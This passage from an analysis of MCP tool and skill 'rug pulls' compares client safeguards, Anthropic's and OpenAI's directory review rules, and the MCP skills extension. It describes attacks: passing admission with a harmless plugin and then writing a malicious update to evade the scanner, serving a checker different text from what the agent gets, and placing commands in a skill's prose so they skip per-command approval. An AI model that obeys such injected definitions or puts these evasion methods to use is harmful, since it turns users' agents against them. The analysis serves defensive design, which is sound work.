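| Claude Code | Low to medium | Shows commands before running them and warns about risky ones |
| Gemini CLI | Medium | Asks the user to confirm commands |
| Cursor | Medium to high | Shows terminal commands and asks for approval |
| Continue | Medium to high | Lets users choose what runs without approval |
| Cline | High | Lets users choose what runs without approval |
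| Langflow | Low to high | Lets users add their own filters |

These ratings come from published reports about each client, not from the tests. A history of severe vulnerabilities lowers a client's rating, so a client that many researchers have examined may be rated worse than one that few have. Cursor asks for approval before running terminal commands and still gets a worse rating than Gemini CLI. The table reasonably summarizes each client's past security problems, but it is a poor guide to how a current version would behave.

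Huang and colleagues tested clients with malicious tool definitions, but they didn't measure whether a client asks for approval again after an approved definition changes. A client could hash every definition and ask about any difference without examining the text, while one with an excellent scanner could still let a cleverly reworded description through. The finding that five clients lacked static validation therefore doesn't establish that those five would miss a change, only that they had no second check if they did.

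Six of the seven clients ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences among those six came from the clients. This suggests that users can't rely on a well-trained model to make up for a client with weak safeguards. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but a comparison that holds the model fixed can't measure how much the model matters.

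### Review by the marketplace

A marketplace can employ people who know what a malicious tool description looks like, and one review protects everyone who uses the listing. It also avoids asking thousands of users the same question. Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories of this kind, but they treat changes differently:

| What the developer changes | Claude's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|
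| Tool definitions on an MCP server | The developer deploys the change without resubmitting | A daily scan publishes changes that pass and holds those it flags |
| Skills and other files in a plugin | The directory validates and scans each new commit | The developer uploads a new package for checks and review |

A plugin here is a package that can contain skills, connections to MCP servers, or both. In both directories, the last approved version of a plugin's files stays available while a new version awaits approval.

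Anthropic's rules for MCP servers leave most of the decision to the developer, who can add, change or remove a tool by updating the server. Changing the tool names that customers read in the public directory requires approval from a reviewer at Anthropic, but the developer can rewrite the descriptions that the model reads without resubmitting them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools on the next connection. By December, Anthropic had removed both statements from the page but kept the rule about resubmission. It may have started checking servers again after they are listed, or it may only have shortened the page.

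OpenAI used to be stricter about changes to published tools than it is now. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported slightly changing one tool description after publication, but ChatGPT kept using the old one, even after a reinstallation. The reply explained that OpenAI stored published definitions as a "reviewed snapshot", and that any change to a description, name or schema needed a new draft, another scan and another review.

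Under its rules as of November 2026, OpenAI scans each published server daily, and changes that pass the automated checks go live without further review. It judges each tool separately. If it flags a change to an existing tool, the approved definition stays in place, and a flagged new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. Developers can appeal to the review team if they think the scanner is wrong, or request an immediate scan if they have just fixed something.

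This makes the check on updates much weaker than the check at admission. To get a plugin with an MCP server into the directory, the developer must supply five test cases that should work, three in which the plugin should not act, a video demonstration and, if the service needs a login, a test account for the reviewers. A later change to a tool's description only has to pass the scan. An attacker planning a rug pull would submit a harmless plugin for admission, then write the malicious update to pass the scan. The scan is still a real obstacle, but how much it stops depends on how well it judges text, and scanners have made many mistakes at that in published tests.

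Storing the definitions also helps protect against a server like Deadbugz, which can send a separate checker different text from what it sends the agent. If ChatGPT uses only the stored definition, the model reads the same text the scanner checked, so an attacker would have to get the harmful text past the scanner. Neither daily scanning nor human review would provide this protection alone.

The same design does not prevent changes to the program behind the definition. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI locks the list of tools, but all calls still go to the developer's live server. The lock would not have stopped a change like postmark-mcp's.

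#### How much a reviewer can cover

The usual objection to central review is scale, but it applies much more strongly to some marketplaces than to others. The connectors directory has just over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. At Bharti's rate, about two of their descriptions would change each day. A small team could read every change even if tool definitions changed several times as often. The community marketplaces for skills have hundreds of thousands of entries and would need a very large staff to do the same.

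Anthropic reserves its most thorough review for a minority of servers. It scans each submitted server automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. It may then select connectors it considers highly useful for Verified review, in which human reviewers test every tool. Both checks cover the tools as they were at the time, and the operator can change them afterwards. Huang and colleagues' comparison rates Claude Desktop well partly because its tools are curated and signed, but for a remote server, curation at listing is evidence only about the version listed that day.

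Marketplace review also doesn't cover changes to pages hosted elsewhere. Both companies check plugin files before a new version goes out, but a web page that a skill links to can change without a new commit or package, as AIR demonstrated. A marketplace could take snapshots of those pages too, but it would then be responsible for a large amount of other people's text, most of which changes for good reasons.

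OpenAI makes developers prove that they control a server's domain, and a developer who wants to move a published server to a new address has to contact OpenAI's support staff. Clients of the MCP registry can't tell such a move from a takeover, as Kraishan pointed out, but OpenAI's staff can ask the developer about it. The rule wouldn't catch an attacker who bought the server's domain after it expired, because the address would stay the same.

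### Skills that a server supplies

Until recently, skills and MCP servers raised separate questions about approval. A new extension to MCP combines these questions by letting a server supply skills over the same connection as its tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025, describes the aim as shipping the manual with the product. For example, a payments server could send the agent a tool for issuing refunds and the company's procedure for deciding who gets a refund.

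Arcade, a company that runs gateways for MCP traffic, explained the mechanism in a post written shortly before the extension was final:

1. When the client connects, the server declares that it supports the extension.
2. The client asks for a list of skills. For each one, the server returns an address, the header of SKILL.md, a revision, and a list of files with the size and hash of each.
3. The client downloads the files it needs, one at a time, and can check each against its hash before saving it.
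4. If the server generates a skill afresh, for instance to suit each customer, it marks the files as dynamic instead of giving fixed hashes.

Arcade presents easy updates as one of the main benefits, since a change on the server reaches every connected agent without a new download. This is also the main risk for defenders, because a client that fetches skills live loses the protection of manual updates, which Noma Security's argument relied on. The operator can rewrite the agent's instructions as easily as a tool description.

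A client can use the hashes to detect a change only if it has kept the ones from the day of approval, as with a publisher's own index of skills. Arcade mentions one client, fast-agent, that keeps copies of skills on disk and refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. Changes to dynamic skills are harder to detect, because there may be no fixed hash to store and two customers can receive different instructions from the same server.

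The draft that Arcade read did include rules for clients to treat skill content as untrusted input and to disclose which server a skill came from. It also required the user's explicit approval for each skill before the client ran any command listed in the skill's header. But a skill's author can ask for the same command in ordinary sentences further down the file. The agent would then run it with whatever permissions it already had, and if the user had approved terminal use for that session, the client might not ask again.

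OpenAI removed the live updates from its version. OpenAI's *Build skills* explains that the company copies the skill from the server when the developer scans it for submission, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, don't fetch the skill again when they run. A developer who changes the skill has to scan it again and submit a new version of the plugin. Arcade complains that this leaves the largest implementation without the headline feature. But it is clearly the safer way to handle approval, because users get the same text that passed the review. It is also slower, since an urgent correction to a refund procedure would have to wait for approval.

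Whether a supplied skill can change after approval therefore depends on the client as well as the server. ChatGPT would keep a fixed copy of the refund skill, but in another client the server could still change it. A user who switched clients would have no obvious reason to suspect this difference.

### A rule in the protocol

If MCP required all clients to withhold a changed definition until someone approved it, users wouldn't have to find out how each product behaves, and developers could plan their updates around one procedure.

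The current rules fall far short of that. MCP lets a server change its tools at any time, and a dishonest server can leave out the change notice. A client that waits for a notice before comparing definitions therefore relies on the operator to report its own rug pull. The client needs to compare definitions every time it receives a tool list, whether or not a notice came first.

A rule about re-approval would be hard to put in place as well as to write. Under its charter, the Model Context Protocol group behind the skills extension can document good practice but cannot set requirements for specific client behaviour. Another group is responsible for registry design. The charter also excludes packages that combine skills and servers, which are what the Claude and OpenAI directories distribute. Each of these limits is sensible for a working group, but a re-approval rule would affect clients,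 registries and packages at once.

Standards also take time, although less than one might expect. By Arcade's account, the skills group began as an interest group on February 1, 2026, and became a working group on April 16. The extension became final on September 13, seven and a half months after the group began. OpenAI had released its own version on August 26, with different limits and no live updates. Clients don't have to support the extension, and the same would be true of ETDI's signed definitions.

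A weaker measure might arrive sooner. Alongside the extension, the Model Context Protocol project published conformance scenarios, which are tests developers can run to check that their software follows the specification. A similar test could connect a client to a harmless server, change one tool description after approval, and record whether the new text reached the model before anyone approved it. Client developers could still ignore the result, but it would help a company choose between two clients more than a general risk rating would.
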